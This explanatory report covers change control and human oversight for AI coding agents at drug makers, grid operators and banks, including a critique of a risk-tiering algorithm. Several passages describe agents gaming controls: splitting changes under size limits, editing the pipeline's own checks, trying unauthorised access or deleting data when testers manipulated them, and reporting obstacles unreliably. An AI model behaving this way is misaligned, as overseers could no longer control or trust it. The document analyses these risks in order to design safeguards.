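The FDA's rules on electronic records and signatures, known as Part 11, apply to both drug and device manufacturers. Each electronic signature must be "unique to one individual", and nobody else may use it (eCFR, *§ 11.100 General requirements*). The firm must verify that individual's identity before issuing the signature (FindLaw). A signature can stand for review, approval, responsibility or authorship, and the record must state which. The firm must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can copy the signature to falsify another record (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020).

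An agent therefore cannot sign for itself or use a manager's signature, and a shared account for the deployment pipeline would not qualify either. The rules do not explicitly exclude AI, but they treat a signature as a replacement for a person's handwritten one and require an identity check, so a coding agent is unlikely to count as an "individual".

However, other rules, not Part 11, determine which records need a signature. Suppose an agent makes 40 changes to the program that prints labels for a medicine. If another rule requires a signed approval for each new version, a person has to sign 40 times. If it requires only a signed procedure for controlling changes, one signature on a standing approval might be enough. A drug manufacturer has to find the rule that requires the signature before it can tell how much an agent may do alone.

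### The EU's unfinished rules on AI in drug factories

In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a draft addition to the EU guide on good manufacturing practice that may restrict how drug manufacturers use AI. The draft advised against using generative AI and large language models in critical manufacturing applications, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. It left other uses open, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

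Many respondents opposed a ban on particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on risk, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations Ongoing Changes and What Lies Ahead*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the restriction and scheduled a workshop on the annex for June and July 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a consultation draft in October. The EMA aimed to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, according to Scilife, which sells software to the industry. Until the annex takes effect, an older annex on computer systems applies, last substantially updated in 2011.

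The restriction could affect coding agents because they run on large language models, but it is unclear how. If an agent writes the program that fills vials with vaccine, and people test the program before use, the model helps to make the software but plays no part in filling the vials. If the agent can also rewrite the program between batches, it is much closer to being part of a critical application. A manufacturer planning to allow such rewrites would be wise to wait for the final text.

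### Changes to the systems that run the grid

Electricity companies in the United States authorise their own changes under mandatory standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the version in force, covers computer systems whose failure could have a medium or high impact on the grid.

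For each system, the company keeps a baseline configuration, which is a record of the operating system, other installed software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline, and update the baseline within 30 days. It must also work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and check afterwards that they still work. For high-impact systems, it must normally test the change before it goes live.

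As an example of evidence, NERC suggests a record of authorisation by "the individual or group with the authority to authorize the change". The requirement does not mention a signature. It also allows whoever made the change to approve it, which makes it weaker on this point than the financial rules that separate those roles.

A new version of NERC's standard, *CIP-010-5*, is more open to automation. Its examples of acceptable evidence include "Change records authorizing systems to automate changes". A company could therefore authorise a system once and let it make many changes, which is in effect a standing approval.

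NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) discusses software that starts copies of a program wherever there is room for them, or installs missing patches before a machine joins the network. The wording was written for this kind of automation but could also cover a coding agent. Because a coding agent's changes are harder to foresee, an auditor would have good reason to ask what limits the company had placed on it.

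The new standard also drops the compulsory baseline. It requires authorisation only for changes that alter how security controls behave, as the company defines them. A correction to how a control-room screen displays voltage might then need no authorisation, even though it could mislead an operator. The checks CIP-010 requires are on security controls, so the company needs other tests to find out whether its software shows the right voltage.

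The new version also does not require authorisation before a change. The drafters set no deadline so that staff making emergency repairs to the grid would not break the rule, and expected them to obtain authorisation afterwards. Because ordinary changes have no deadline either, a company might argue that a manager can authorise an agent's ordinary changes after they go live, which the EU's Article 17 does not allow banks to do. That argument would fit poorly with the standard's stated purpose, which is to prevent unauthorised changes as well as detect them.

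Both versions require companies to check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least once every 35 days. Agents working at a tenth of the pace of Stripe's could make 650 changes between checks.

FERC approved the new version in March 2026 (*Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026). It becomes mandatory in 2028, but companies can adopt it early, 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), so the first early adoption date was in late November 2026.

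FERC was content for companies to authorise their own automation, but it objected to one part of the package that would let them make unreported exceptions to some requirements, including the 35-day check. A company would have to show that a system was incapable of meeting a requirement and protect the system in another way. FERC ordered NERC to set criteria for these exceptions and make companies report them.

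### Regulator, firm or named person

| Rule or guidance | Who permits the change? | Can one permission cover many future changes? | Must a person sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The FDA in advance, and the manufacturer under its quality system | Yes, if the plan describes them | The three parts of the plan set no signature rule |
| FDA guidance on factory software | The manufacturer, which notifies the FDA of some changes | No specific advice | Recommended where appropriate, mainly for high-risk functions |
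| FDA signature rules (Part 11) | Whoever another rule or the firm designates | Depends on the rule that requires the signature | Yes, wherever a record needs a signature |
| CIP-010-4, in force | The electricity company | No express rule; the example is a record for each change | No express rule |
| CIP-010-5, mandatory from 2028 | The electricity company | Yes, by authorising a system to automate them | No express rule |

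Giving the regulator authority benefits patients, who cannot judge the stroke software for themselves. The FDA does not profit from an early release, and a manager with a deadline cannot loosen its conditions. But this arrangement can delay repairs. If the company finds that its software misses strokes on one make of scanner, and the plan does not cover the repair, patients may have to wait for a new submission.

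An electricity company can authorise a repair the same day it finds a fault. It can widen an AI agent's permission just as quickly, and outsiders may not learn of the change until the next audit.

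## Approving a class of changes in advance

When an electricity company authorises a system to automate its changes, a person approves a rule and software applies it to each change. A bank can do the same for small fixes to its payments screen, and the payment card industry's advice on AI allows this kind of blanket approval.

Suppose a manager at the bank signs such a rule. When an agent submits a pull request, the deployment pipeline checks which files and how many lines the agent changed, runs the tests, and counts the changes already deployed that day. If the change meets every condition, the pipeline deploys it without asking the manager again. Otherwise, it sends the change to a person.

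The manager never sees the code, so the wording of the rule matters a great deal. "Small, low-risk fixes" would be a poor rule because two engineers could easily disagree about which changes it covers.

### What the approval has to specify

A usable rule is closer to this invented example for the payments screen.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems | The code that displays pending card payments, and no other program |
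| Kinds of change | Corrections to wording, layout and display, but nothing that alters how the bank fetches, stores or moves payments |
| Agent | One named agent, with a fixed model version and fixed instructions |
| Tests | Every existing test passes, and the agent has not edited any of them |
| Size | At most 50 changed lines, counting all changes made for the same request |
| Rate | At most five changes a day |
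| Monitoring | 5% of customers get the new version for two hours before everyone else does |
| Expiry | Six months after signature |
| Suspension | Any rollback, or an unexplained fall of more than 2% in the number of payments shown |

The pipeline can measure most of these itself, which is safer than relying on the agent's description of its own work. The kind of change is the hardest to measure. A bank can approximate it by listing the files the agent may edit, although some harmless changes to other files will then need a person's approval.

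The suspension condition is meant to catch faults that cause no crash or error. If duplicates make up 0.5% of the payments on the screen, a correct fix should reduce the number shown by about 0.5%. A fall of 3% would suggest that the agent has also hidden genuine payments, such as one for a second coffee from the same café.

Expiry matters because the system can change while the rule stays the same. For example, a payments screen might only display information in March. If another team adds a button in June that cancels a payment, the same rule could let an agent change code that moves money.

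In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, consulted on how financial firms should adopt AI. The FSB prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see results. It also suggests that firms define triggers for switching from one form of human oversight to another. A suspension condition is a trigger of this kind.

A rule should list both what agents may do and what they may not do. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* suggests setting these limits according to an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. A firm might prohibit some actions and require one or two people to approve others.

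Before signing, the bank should try to make the agent break the rule. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB's final report, published in October, describes a life insurer whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

### Kang's scheme for sorting changes

A bank with hundreds of systems also needs a way to decide which changes could qualify for standing approval. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes an algorithm that sorts coding tasks into three tiers of oversight based on four properties of each task.

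Regulatory impact is "strategic" if the code affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight. Kang works mainly from the Bank of Thailand's policy, where these functions include approving credit, new accounts and transfers. Customer proximity is direct, indirect or internal. Reversibility is full, partial or none, depending on whether the bank could roll the change back without harming customers. Data sensitivity depends on whether the agent sees personal, business or public data while writing the code.

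The software also calculates how confident it is in these four answers. It then applies the following tests in order and stops at the first one that gives a result:

1. If the change affects a strategic function, it goes to Tier 1.
2. If it affects customers directly, it goes to Tier 2.
3. If it affects customers indirectly and involves personal data, it goes to Tier 2.
4. If it affects customers indirectly and is irreversible, it goes to Tier 2.
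5. If the software's confidence is below a threshold set by the bank, the change goes to Tier 1.
6. If the changed code is linked to a strategic function, it goes to Tier 1 when the link is direct and to Tier 2 when it runs through other programs.
7. Anything left goes to Tier 3.

Three of Kang's examples each end up in a different tier.

| Change | Regulatory impact | Customer proximity | Reversibility | Data | Tier |
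|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify the credit approval threshold | Strategic | Direct | None | Personal | 1 |
| Update the transfer screen in the banking app | Not strategic | Direct | Full | Business | 2 |
| Add a field to an internal log | Not strategic | Internal | Full | Public | 3 |

The credit threshold does not pass the first test. Before the agent writes any code in Tier 1, it must hand control to a person, who reviews the proposed approach, changes it if necessary and approves it. After the agent writes and tests the code, a person reviews the evidence and authorises deployment.

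The transfer screen passes the first test because it is not strategic, but it does not get past the second. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code on its own, and a person approves the deployment.

The logging field triggers none of the tests on the list, so the change falls in Tier 3. The pipeline deploys it without a human decision, and software monitors the result. Only Tier 3 is a standing approval, because a person still approves every deployment in the other two tiers.

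All three tiers require a record of the classification, a trace of how the agent produced the code, test and security scan results, and monitoring data. Tiers 1 and 2 also require the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation. Tier 1 further requires a record of when the review took place, the reasons for the decision and any changes the reviewer made. Tier 3 needs only an automatic authorisation, so its evidence doesn't include anyone's name. A bank should also record which standing approval covered the change and which version was in force.

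### Where the algorithm gives the wrong answer

Kang presents two theorems about the algorithm's safety, but the algorithm as printed satisfies neither. The first, monotonicity, is that raising any of the four risks never reduces oversight. The second is that the algorithm never gives a change too little oversight, provided the software either has the facts right or detects its own uncertainty.

If the software classifies a change to an internal program with low confidence, the change passes the customer tests, fails the confidence test and goes to Tier 1, where a human checks the agent's approach. A change that customers will see directly loses that check, even when the software's confidence is equally low, because the direct-customer test sends it to Tier 2 before the confidence test can run.

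The dependency test has the same problem, and Kang's transfer screen may be an example. The screen presumably sends requests to the program that approves transfers, which is a strategic function under the Thai policy. That direct link would put the change to the screen in Tier 1, but the algorithm has already assigned it to Tier 2. A change to an internal tool with the same link would go to Tier 1.

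The simplest fix is to run every test and use the strictest result. This would put more changes in Tier 1, perhaps including a new colour for the transfer button, so the bank would also need a more detailed record of which parts of the screen can affect a transfer.

That repair would leave another gap, because the algorithm does not use the answers on reversibility and data for internal changes. Suppose an agent writes a script that permanently deletes old customer records from an internal archive. If the software's confidence in its answers is high and it finds no link to a strategic function, the script goes to Tier 3 and runs without anyone approving it. Yet Kang describes Tier 3 as being for changes that are low risk in every respect. Sending every irreversible change to at least Tier 2 would close this gap.

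The definition of data sensitivity is also too narrow, because it covers only the data the agent sees while it works. An agent given invented customer records could write a program that handles millions of real ones, and the change would not count as involving personal data.

Changes to the deployment pipeline need more oversight than Kang gives them. In one example, an agent adds retry logic to the pipeline, and Kang puts the change in Tier 3 because the pipeline is internal. If the pipeline retries failed tests and allows three attempts, a fault that makes a test fail half the time would go undetected 87.5% of the time. This would weaken the checks on every later change, including changes to credit approval.

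Barnes and colleagues distinguish "data-plane" authority, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test, from "control-plane" authority over the pipeline's settings and approval steps. A standing approval should normally exclude control-plane authority, because an agent that can edit the checks can make its own changes qualify for approval.

These faults are fairly easy to repair, and outsiders can find them only because Kang published the algorithm in full. A bank could check every case in its own version. Kang's four properties have 54 possible combinations, which become 324 cases when combined with high or low confidence and a direct, indirect or absent link to a strategic function. A person could read through the results in a day or two, before the software applied them to thousands of changes.

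### How much speed the scheme preserves

Kang estimates that the scheme would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of agents working without oversight, with a central estimate of 91%. These figures come from a model, not from observing a firm, as the paper acknowledges. The central estimate assumes that 70% of changes go to Tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% go to Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% go to Tier 1 and keep 55%:

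(0.70 × 98%) + (0.20 × 85%) + (0.10 × 55%) = 91.1%

The result depends heavily on how changes are split among the tiers. If a payment firm had 40% of its changes in Tier 1, 40% in Tier 2 and only 20% in Tier 3, the result at the same speeds would be about 76%.

Averaging speeds also slightly overstates the overall speed if agents handle changes one after another, because slow changes take up more of the time. A driver who covers half the distance at 100 km/h and half at 50 km/h averages 67 km/h, not 75. With this correction, Kang's central estimate falls to 88%, and the range becomes 78% to 96%.

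The assumed speed for Tier 1 may be too high as well. In another of Kang's examples, lowering a loan threshold takes about four hours with full oversight. If full oversight slowed the agent to 55% of its unsupervised speed, the agent would need more than two hours to do the job alone, which seems long for changing a threshold.

If a substantial share of changes are low-risk, sorting changes by risk should still be faster than giving every change Tier 1 oversight, which Kang estimates would preserve only 45% to 65% of the speed. But a bank should measure its own mix of changes before promising a 91% figure.

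### When a good record justifies less oversight

Under Kang's scheme, a bank can move a type of change to a lower tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments. Monitoring must have found no anomalies, people must have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, and the compliance function must agree.

Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15%, and an exact calculation gives nearly the same. If each change has the same probability p of failing, and failures are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For 20 changes:

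(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 13.9%

In other words, the record is compatible with about one change in seven failing.

| Clean changes in a row | Failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Time needed at ten changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10 weeks |
| 299 | 1.0% | 7 months |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Nearly 6 years |

A type of change can also qualify by luck if it is attempted enough times. One that fails 13.9% of the time will take about 137 changes on average to reach its first run of 20 clean deployments. Under Kang's scheme, a type of change returns to stricter oversight when monitoring finds an anomaly, but it does not need a longer clean run to qualify again.

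The record also reflects the work of the people the bank is about to remove from the process. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are harmful and the person approving Tier 2 deployments stops 60% of them. Only 0.8% of its changes reach customers and cause harm, so the record looks good. Once the bank moves the work to Tier 3, the figure rises to 2%. A bank should therefore count a harmful change as a failure even if someone rejected it. Kang's 5% limit is too loose for this purpose, because a type of change could qualify while people were rightly rejecting 4% of the agent's proposals.

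Some faults also take time to appear. A mistake in a monthly interest calculation may go unnoticed until the end of the month, so a deployment should not count as clean the day after it goes live.

Requiring 299 changes without a failure can rule out a type of change whose true failure rate is below 1%. A type that fails 0.5% of the time would pass this test only 22% of the time. A bank could instead allow one failure in 473 changes, which gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

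The amount of evidence needed depends on what a failure costs. In the break-even calculation, where a review costs £100 and catches 60% of defects, dropping review at a 13.9% failure rate saves money only if a defect costs less than about £1,200. Twenty clean changes might therefore be enough evidence for an internal log, but not for a payments program.

All these figures hold only if failures are independent. If an agent makes 299 nearly identical changes in an afternoon, the bank learns much less than it would from 299 varied changes over several months.

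### Why a new model may reset the count

A clean record applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and tests that produced it. A new model can behave differently in all its work at once. OpenAI's latest models, for example, were less reliable than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles, so a bank whose rule relied on the agent to report skipped checks would have been safer with GPT-6 Astra.

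Kang's reasons to tighten oversight include security incidents, regulatory changes and a wider scope of work, but not a new model version. JPMorgan Chase advises firms to consider how an agent would respond if an update changed the behaviour of a model or system it depends on.

However, restarting the count at every model release could make standing approval impossible. If a supplier released a new model every three months, a team making ten qualifying changes a week would record only about 130 changes with each model and never reach 299.

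Some of the old evidence remains useful, because the tests, monitoring and rollback have not changed. The bank can give the new model the requests behind several hundred past changes, run its solutions on a test system and compare them with what went live. This comparison could reveal new kinds of mistake before they reach anyone, though it cannot show how customers would react. The bank could then let the new model make one change a day and raise the limit gradually.

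To do this, the bank has to know when the model changes and be able to keep using the old one for a while. The FSB recommends version control that lets firms return to an earlier configuration. If a supplier controls the model and the firm can't revert it, the FSB expects a contract that gives the firm timely information, along with other safeguards.

### The case for approving rules instead of outputs

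The strongest reason to approve a rule instead of each change is that reviewers can spend far longer on one rule than on each of the thousands of changes it covers. They can also test the proposed rule on last year's changes to see which ones it would have allowed.

GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* argues that human accountability is effective when people design rules and handle the cases that software refers to them, but not when they review outputs in real time. GOLDAi wants firms to keep authority outside the AI model. The model proposes an action, which goes ahead only if a separate system permits it under the firm's rules. That system can also attach conditions, deny the action or refer it to a person. The company's founder discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent on parts of this design.

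Firms with no such product to sell also see limits to human review. JPMorgan Chase argues that effective oversight does not always require a person in real time and that occasional checks may be enough for lower-risk systems. It still regards human approval as an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's June recommendations.

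GOLDAi cites one of the FSB's case studies in support. An AI agent at a bank proposes rules for detecting fraud, and the fraud team approves every rule before the bank uses it. Those rules are the agent's output, so the equivalent for software would be a person reading every change before it goes live. The case shows that people can approve a rule that then applies to many transactions, but it doesn't show that a bank can safely approve code nobody has read.

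A standing approval is harder to judge than a fraud rule because it covers programs that do not yet exist. It therefore works best where the agent's code can have only a narrow range of effects, whatever the agent writes. For example, a change that can only alter on-screen text might mislead customers, but it cannot move their money.

GOLDAi acknowledges that a system that applies rules consistently can be consistently wrong. Suppose the bank lets agents edit every file in a folder called "display", and one of those files calculates a customer's available balance. The pipeline would allow every agent change to that calculation until somebody noticed. The bank could then correct the rule and search its records for every change to that file, which is much easier than working out which of 40 reviewers had made the same mistake.

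### Misclassified changes

The confidence test catches changes that the software rates with low confidence, but it misses errors rated with high confidence. Kang lists this as a limitation. Such an error could occur if the bank's register of strategic functions were out of date, or if an engineer had labelled a program as internal years before another team began using it for credit decisions.

Kang recommends first running the algorithm in "shadow mode", in which it classifies changes without affecting them and people compare its results with their own judgement. Overall accuracy is a poor measure. If ten changes in 1,000 affect credit decisions, software that labelled everything low risk would be 99% accurate and miss all ten. The bank needs to know how many high-risk changes the software would send to Tier 3. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them, people would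 have to check 299 high-risk changes and find no misses.

If an AI model sorts the changes, it may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* warns the FSB of "correlated control failure", where firms' controls depend on the same few models. This can also happen inside one bank. A fixed list of sensitive files would not have this weakness, though somebody has to keep it up to date.

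### Large changes in small pieces

A limit of 50 lines does not prevent a 250-line change if the agent can submit it in five parts. Suppose the agent is building a new way to refund customers. Its first four pull requests add code that no other program uses yet, so each one looks harmless. The fifth includes the line that switches the feature on. The bank has then launched a refund system that nobody approved, even though each part met the size limit.

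An agent might split a large change into several small ones without trying to evade the rule, because engineers often do this to make faults easier to find. The hypothetical rule for the payments screen therefore counts all changes made for the same request together. An agent could still open several requests for one job, so the bank should also limit the total lines agents may change in a system each week. Switching on a new feature should need its own approval, however short the change.

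### Small changes that interact

Changes that are safe separately can also be harmful together. Suppose one agent makes the transfer screen resend a request if it gets no answer within five seconds. Another agent lets the transfers program wait up to eight seconds for a fraud check. Each change is small and passes its own tests. But when a fraud check takes six seconds, the screen resends the request, and the bank may transfer the money twice.

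The number of possible interactions between changes grows faster than the number of changes. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. Most pairs are unrelated, but applying a rule to one change at a time cannot reveal the pairs that interact.

Rerunning the tests on the combined code before each deployment helps if a test covers the whole transfer, including a slow fraud check. Limiting how many changes are deployed each day also makes faults easier to trace. If a problem takes two days to appear, a bank that deploys ten changes a day has about 20 to investigate, while one that deploys 200 a day has about 400.

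As with trading algorithms, the bank should also periodically compare the whole system with the last version a person examined. For the payments screen, an engineer could spend an hour each month using the current version alongside the previous month's, looking for differences nobody asked for.

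## Who in the firm may grant the permission

Several managers at the bank could plausibly sign the standing approval for the payments screen. The head of payments wants the fixes and will hear from customers if one goes wrong. The head of engineering knows how the agent behaves but has releases to deliver. A risk officer gains nothing from faster releases and may take some of the blame for a failure.

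Permission involves six decisions. Someone has to allow agents into the deployment pipeline, set the risk classes, grant standing approval for each system, approve single changes that no standing approval covers, approve emergency changes, and suspend an agent that goes wrong. A bank may decide once a year whether to allow agents, but it may have to approve 40 single changes a day, so the same person can't sensibly do both.

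### What each candidate knows and wants

The table describes the roles that eight candidates usually have in a bank. The chief information officer runs the bank's technology, and the change manager runs its change procedure. A system's business owner is the manager whose product depends on it, such as the head of payments.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Independence from those who make changes | Power to stop the work |
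|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or its risk committee | How much loss the bank can bear; little about code | Mixed | High | Complete, but it meets only a few times a year |
| Chief information officer | Technology across the bank | Speed, tempered by blame for outages | Low, since the engineers work for them | Complete and immediate |
| Head of engineering | How the systems and agents behave | Speed | Low | Immediate |
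| Business owner | Customers, and what a failure would cost them | Speed, tempered by complaints and losses | Low, since they usually request the changes | Can stop requests for their own system |
| Change manager | Past failures, release dates and freezes | Caution | Depends on whom they report to | Can hold any release |
| Risk function | Risks and controls across the bank; rarely the code | Caution | High | Only if the bank gives it a veto |
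| Internal audit | Whether controls work | Little either way | Highest, while it takes no decisions | None directly; it reports to the board |
| Software vendor | Its own product, but not the bank's systems | Speed, since more use brings in more money | None where its own product is concerned | Can withdraw or alter the product |

An incentive to favour speed can be useful, because an over-cautious approver also costs the bank money. Suppose ending individual approval for small fixes would save £300,000 a year in staff time and cause £100,000 a year in extra losses, including customers' losses. The bank should probably make that change, but a risk officer whose bonus depends only on incidents would refuse it. A head of engineering whose bonus depends only on delivery would agree to it even if the losses were £500,000. The business owner is the most likely to compare the saving with the losses,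 provided the bank charges staff time and losses to the same budget.

### Allowing agents and setting the risk classes

The board or its risk committee should decide whether agents may deploy code at all. An agent that repeats one mistake across hundreds of services could halt the bank's operations, and the board decides how much of that risk the bank will take. In the June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), boards and senior managers set the boundaries for AI and may prohibit some uses, such as "fully automated decision-making in critical business areas". A board that adopted this wording would have to specify whether it covers an agent that deploys code to the payments system, because the bank's engineers could reasonably read it either way.

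The chief information officer knows far more about the pipeline than the board does and could decide within a day. But an executive who has promised savings from coding agents has a strong reason to grant the permission. If the board decides instead, most of what it hears about agents will come from that executive or from a vendor's demonstration. To compensate, it can ask the risk function for a separate assessment and let the permission expire after a year, so that it has to look at the results before renewing it.

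The board's limits also have to be precise enough to act on. Ekrem N, who responded to the FSB's consultation, wants each limit to have a measurable indicator, a trigger and a named person who acts when the firm crosses the limit. A statement such as "We have a low appetite for technology risk" has none of these. A usable limit might be that agents' changes may cause no more than two customer-visible incidents a month, with a named change manager suspending every standing approval if there is a third.

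Setting the risk classes determines how many changes a person will see. If 4,000 changes a year affect how the bank displays balances, one edit that moves them from Kang's Tier 2, where a person approves each deployment, to Tier 3, where nobody does, removes 4,000 human approvals a year.

The change manager, who has the records of past failures, could draft the classes with help from the head of engineering and business owners. The head of engineering knows which programs depend on each other, and business owners know which mistakes hurt customers. None of them should set the classes alone. Different business owners might put identical changes in different classes, and a head of engineering would be deciding how closely other people check engineering's own tools. The risk function would have to agree to the classes before they took effect.

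The drawback is that the risk function would share responsibility for something it later monitors. But agreeing a definition is close to its usual work of challenging other people's assessments, much closer than approving individual changes would be. A vendor's default classes are a poor substitute, because the vendor doesn't know which of the bank's programs calculate balances.

### Standing approvals and single changes

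Before a bank grants standing approval for a system, someone has to decide whether the losses an agent might cause are acceptable. The business owner is best placed to do this because they know best how an error on a payments screen affects customers. Someone also has to decide whether the approval's conditions would limit the agent to the changes the bank intends to allow.

Business owners should not approve changes to their own systems. They request most of those changes, so in the EU they would fail Article 17's test of independence. The article probably also rules out the head of engineering, whose teams run the agent. A change manager can give the approval if they report to someone outside both groups, such as the chief operating officer. A change manager who reports to the head of engineering would be formally independent but not independent in practice.

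The risk function is independent, but if it signed the approval, it would later have to monitor its own decision. It can have a right to object instead. The bank should require a written answer, because if silence counted as agreement, approvals would go through whenever the risk function was busy.

Two people who sign the same approval may check it less carefully than one person would, because each can assume the other has done it. The bank can avoid this by having them sign different statements. The head of payments might confirm that losses of up to £50,000 a year from these fixes are acceptable. The change manager might confirm that, for each condition, they have watched the pipeline reject a test change that broke it.

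In its draft, the FSB regards human oversight as meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", which is a useful test for single changes. The head of payments usually cannot read the code, and a risk officer would have to learn every system in the bank. A junior engineer might find the fault but not dare to hold up a project that the chief information officer has announced.

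An experienced engineer from another team is the closest fit for granting the permission, as long as the head of engineering cannot overrule a refusal. This engineer will know the system less well than the people who work on it every day, but can use a code review by one of them to decide whether to approve the change.

If a change affects prices or moves money, the business owner should also confirm that the bank wants that effect. Material changes to trading algorithms need approval from the person senior management has designated, regardless of the bank's own approval scheme.

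### Emergencies and suspension

In an emergency, waiting for the right approver can do more damage than letting someone less suitable decide. If payments fail at 3 a.m. and an agent has a tested repair by 3.10, a 40-minute search for the chief information officer could harm customers more than a mediocre repair would. The manager in charge of the incident should be able to approve the repair alone, because they are awake and have the latest information. The business owner, if anyone can reach them, may help to judge whether customers would be better off with a partial service or none, but the board and internal audit have nothing useful to add during the incident.

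Teams with a deadline may start calling ordinary changes emergencies. The change manager should therefore review every emergency approval on the next working day and have the power to reverse the change. Where possible, the incident manager should try a rollback before a new repair, because this restores a version that someone has already approved.

Suspending an agent should need less authority than any of the other five decisions. A mistaken suspension delays some work, while a missed one may let a fault spread to hundreds of services. If 12 people could each suspend the agents alone, and each did so wrongly once a year for half a day, the bank would lose only six days of the agents' work a year. The people with this authority can include engineers on call, the business owner, the change manager and the risk function, and software can suspend an agent too. Both people who signed the standing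 approval should have to agree to a restart, because the team waiting for its changes has a reason to conclude that nothing was wrong.

Stopping an agent at a bad moment can also do harm. If someone halts it between two linked deployments, the transfer screen may be on a new version while the transfers program is on an old one. JPMorgan Chase suggests that, where appropriate, agents should be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand the job to a person. Engineers should work out in advance which of these is safe for each system, so that whoever suspends the agent doesn't have to work it out then.

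A vendor should not grant any of the six permissions, because it earns more when the bank uses its agents more. It could come close to granting one by accident if an update switched on automatic approval in its product. In the draft, the FSB describes banks that read vendors' release notes to find new, unapproved AI features. A vendor can also stop an agent without the bank's consent by withdrawing the model, so the bank needs people who can take over the work.

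Internal audit should stay out of all six decisions because it would lose its independence by taking part. If its auditors think an agent is dangerous, they can report this to the board and to the people with authority to suspend the agent.

### One design for a mid-sized bank

The table gives one defensible allocation. It is not a standard, and it assumes that the change manager reports to the chief operating officer.

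| Decision | Who decides | Who else takes part | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow agents in the pipeline | The board's risk committee | The chief information officer proposes; the risk function gives its own assessment | Once a year |
| Set the risk classes | The change manager | The head of engineering and business owners advise; the risk function must agree | Twice a year, and after any serious incident |
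| Grant standing approval for a system | The change manager | The business owner must accept the possible losses; the risk function may object | Every six months for each system |
| Approve a single change | A senior engineer from outside the requesting team | A teammate reviews the code; the business owner confirms changes to prices or money | About 40 times a day |
| Approve an emergency change | The manager in charge of the incident | The change manager examines the approval the next working day | When needed |
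| Suspend an agent | Any of about 12 named people, or software | The change manager and business owner must both agree to a restart | When needed |

A mid-sized bank could probably staff this. Suppose it makes 35,000 changes a year, the average in the FCA's review, and 70% qualify for standing approval, as Kang assumes. The other 10,500 need individual decisions. At 15 minutes each, these take 2,625 hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time engineers. If 100 systems have standing approvals that last six months, the change manager has 200 approvals to consider each year. At three hours each, they would take 600 hours, more than a third of a working year, so the change manager would need a deputy.

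The design gives the change manager a lot of power. If the post is junior or mainly administrative, the change manager is unlikely to refuse the head of payments, and the separation will fail even though every form is correctly signed. The bank would have to appoint someone senior enough to say no, and judge them on delays as well as failures so that they don't refuse everything.

A bank could instead let the chief information officer set the classes and grant the standing approvals. That would be faster and make it clearer who decided. But the same executive would then run the agents and set their limits, which in the EU would be hard to reconcile with Article 17. A payment firm with two engineers cannot fill all the roles in either design. It could let one engineer approve what the other's agent writes, and exclude any code that moves money from its standing approvals.

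### What the FSB expects people to watch

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT, it contains 12 voluntary practices, four on organisation-wide governance and eight on managing AI throughout its life. Large firms and critical functions may need more extensive safeguards than small firms and low-risk uses. During the consultation, GFMA (2026), a financial industry association, asked the FSB to keep the guidance principles-based and the practices and case studies from becoming prescriptive. A bank therefore cannot defend its choice of approver merely by citing the FSB.

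The June draft builds on the three lines of defence and says firms should keep audit, risk management and testing separate from development teams. It also says they should assign monitoring of a deployed AI system to staff who did not design or build it, and document who is responsible at each stage. On this advice, the engineers who run the payments agent should not be the only people watching how many payments appear on the screen.

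The FSB acknowledges in the draft that people cannot watch agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows, because one agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal. If a bank's agents made 140 changes a day and took 300 steps on each, a person who spent five seconds on every step would need 58 hours to review one day's changes.

The draft therefore describes several forms of human oversight. A "human in the loop" approves every decision, a "human on the loop" intervenes periodically or when something looks wrong, and a "human in command" decides how much autonomy the AI has and sets its limits. The FSB aims the last form at highly autonomous systems such as agents. Someone who approves a single change is in the loop, while the people who set the risk classes and grant standing approvals are in command. This supports approving rules in advance, although the FSB was writing about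 AI in general, not about deploying code. AI may do some of the monitoring, but the FSB holds that firms and individuals remain accountable.

The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two relevant changes in the final version. The FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, and it wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. This is compatible with the limits on continuous monitoring, because a person has to step in only when an agent is about to do something consequential, such as altering a database. If one in ten of the 140 daily changes needed approval and each decision took five minutes, approvals would take 70 minutes of someone's time each day.

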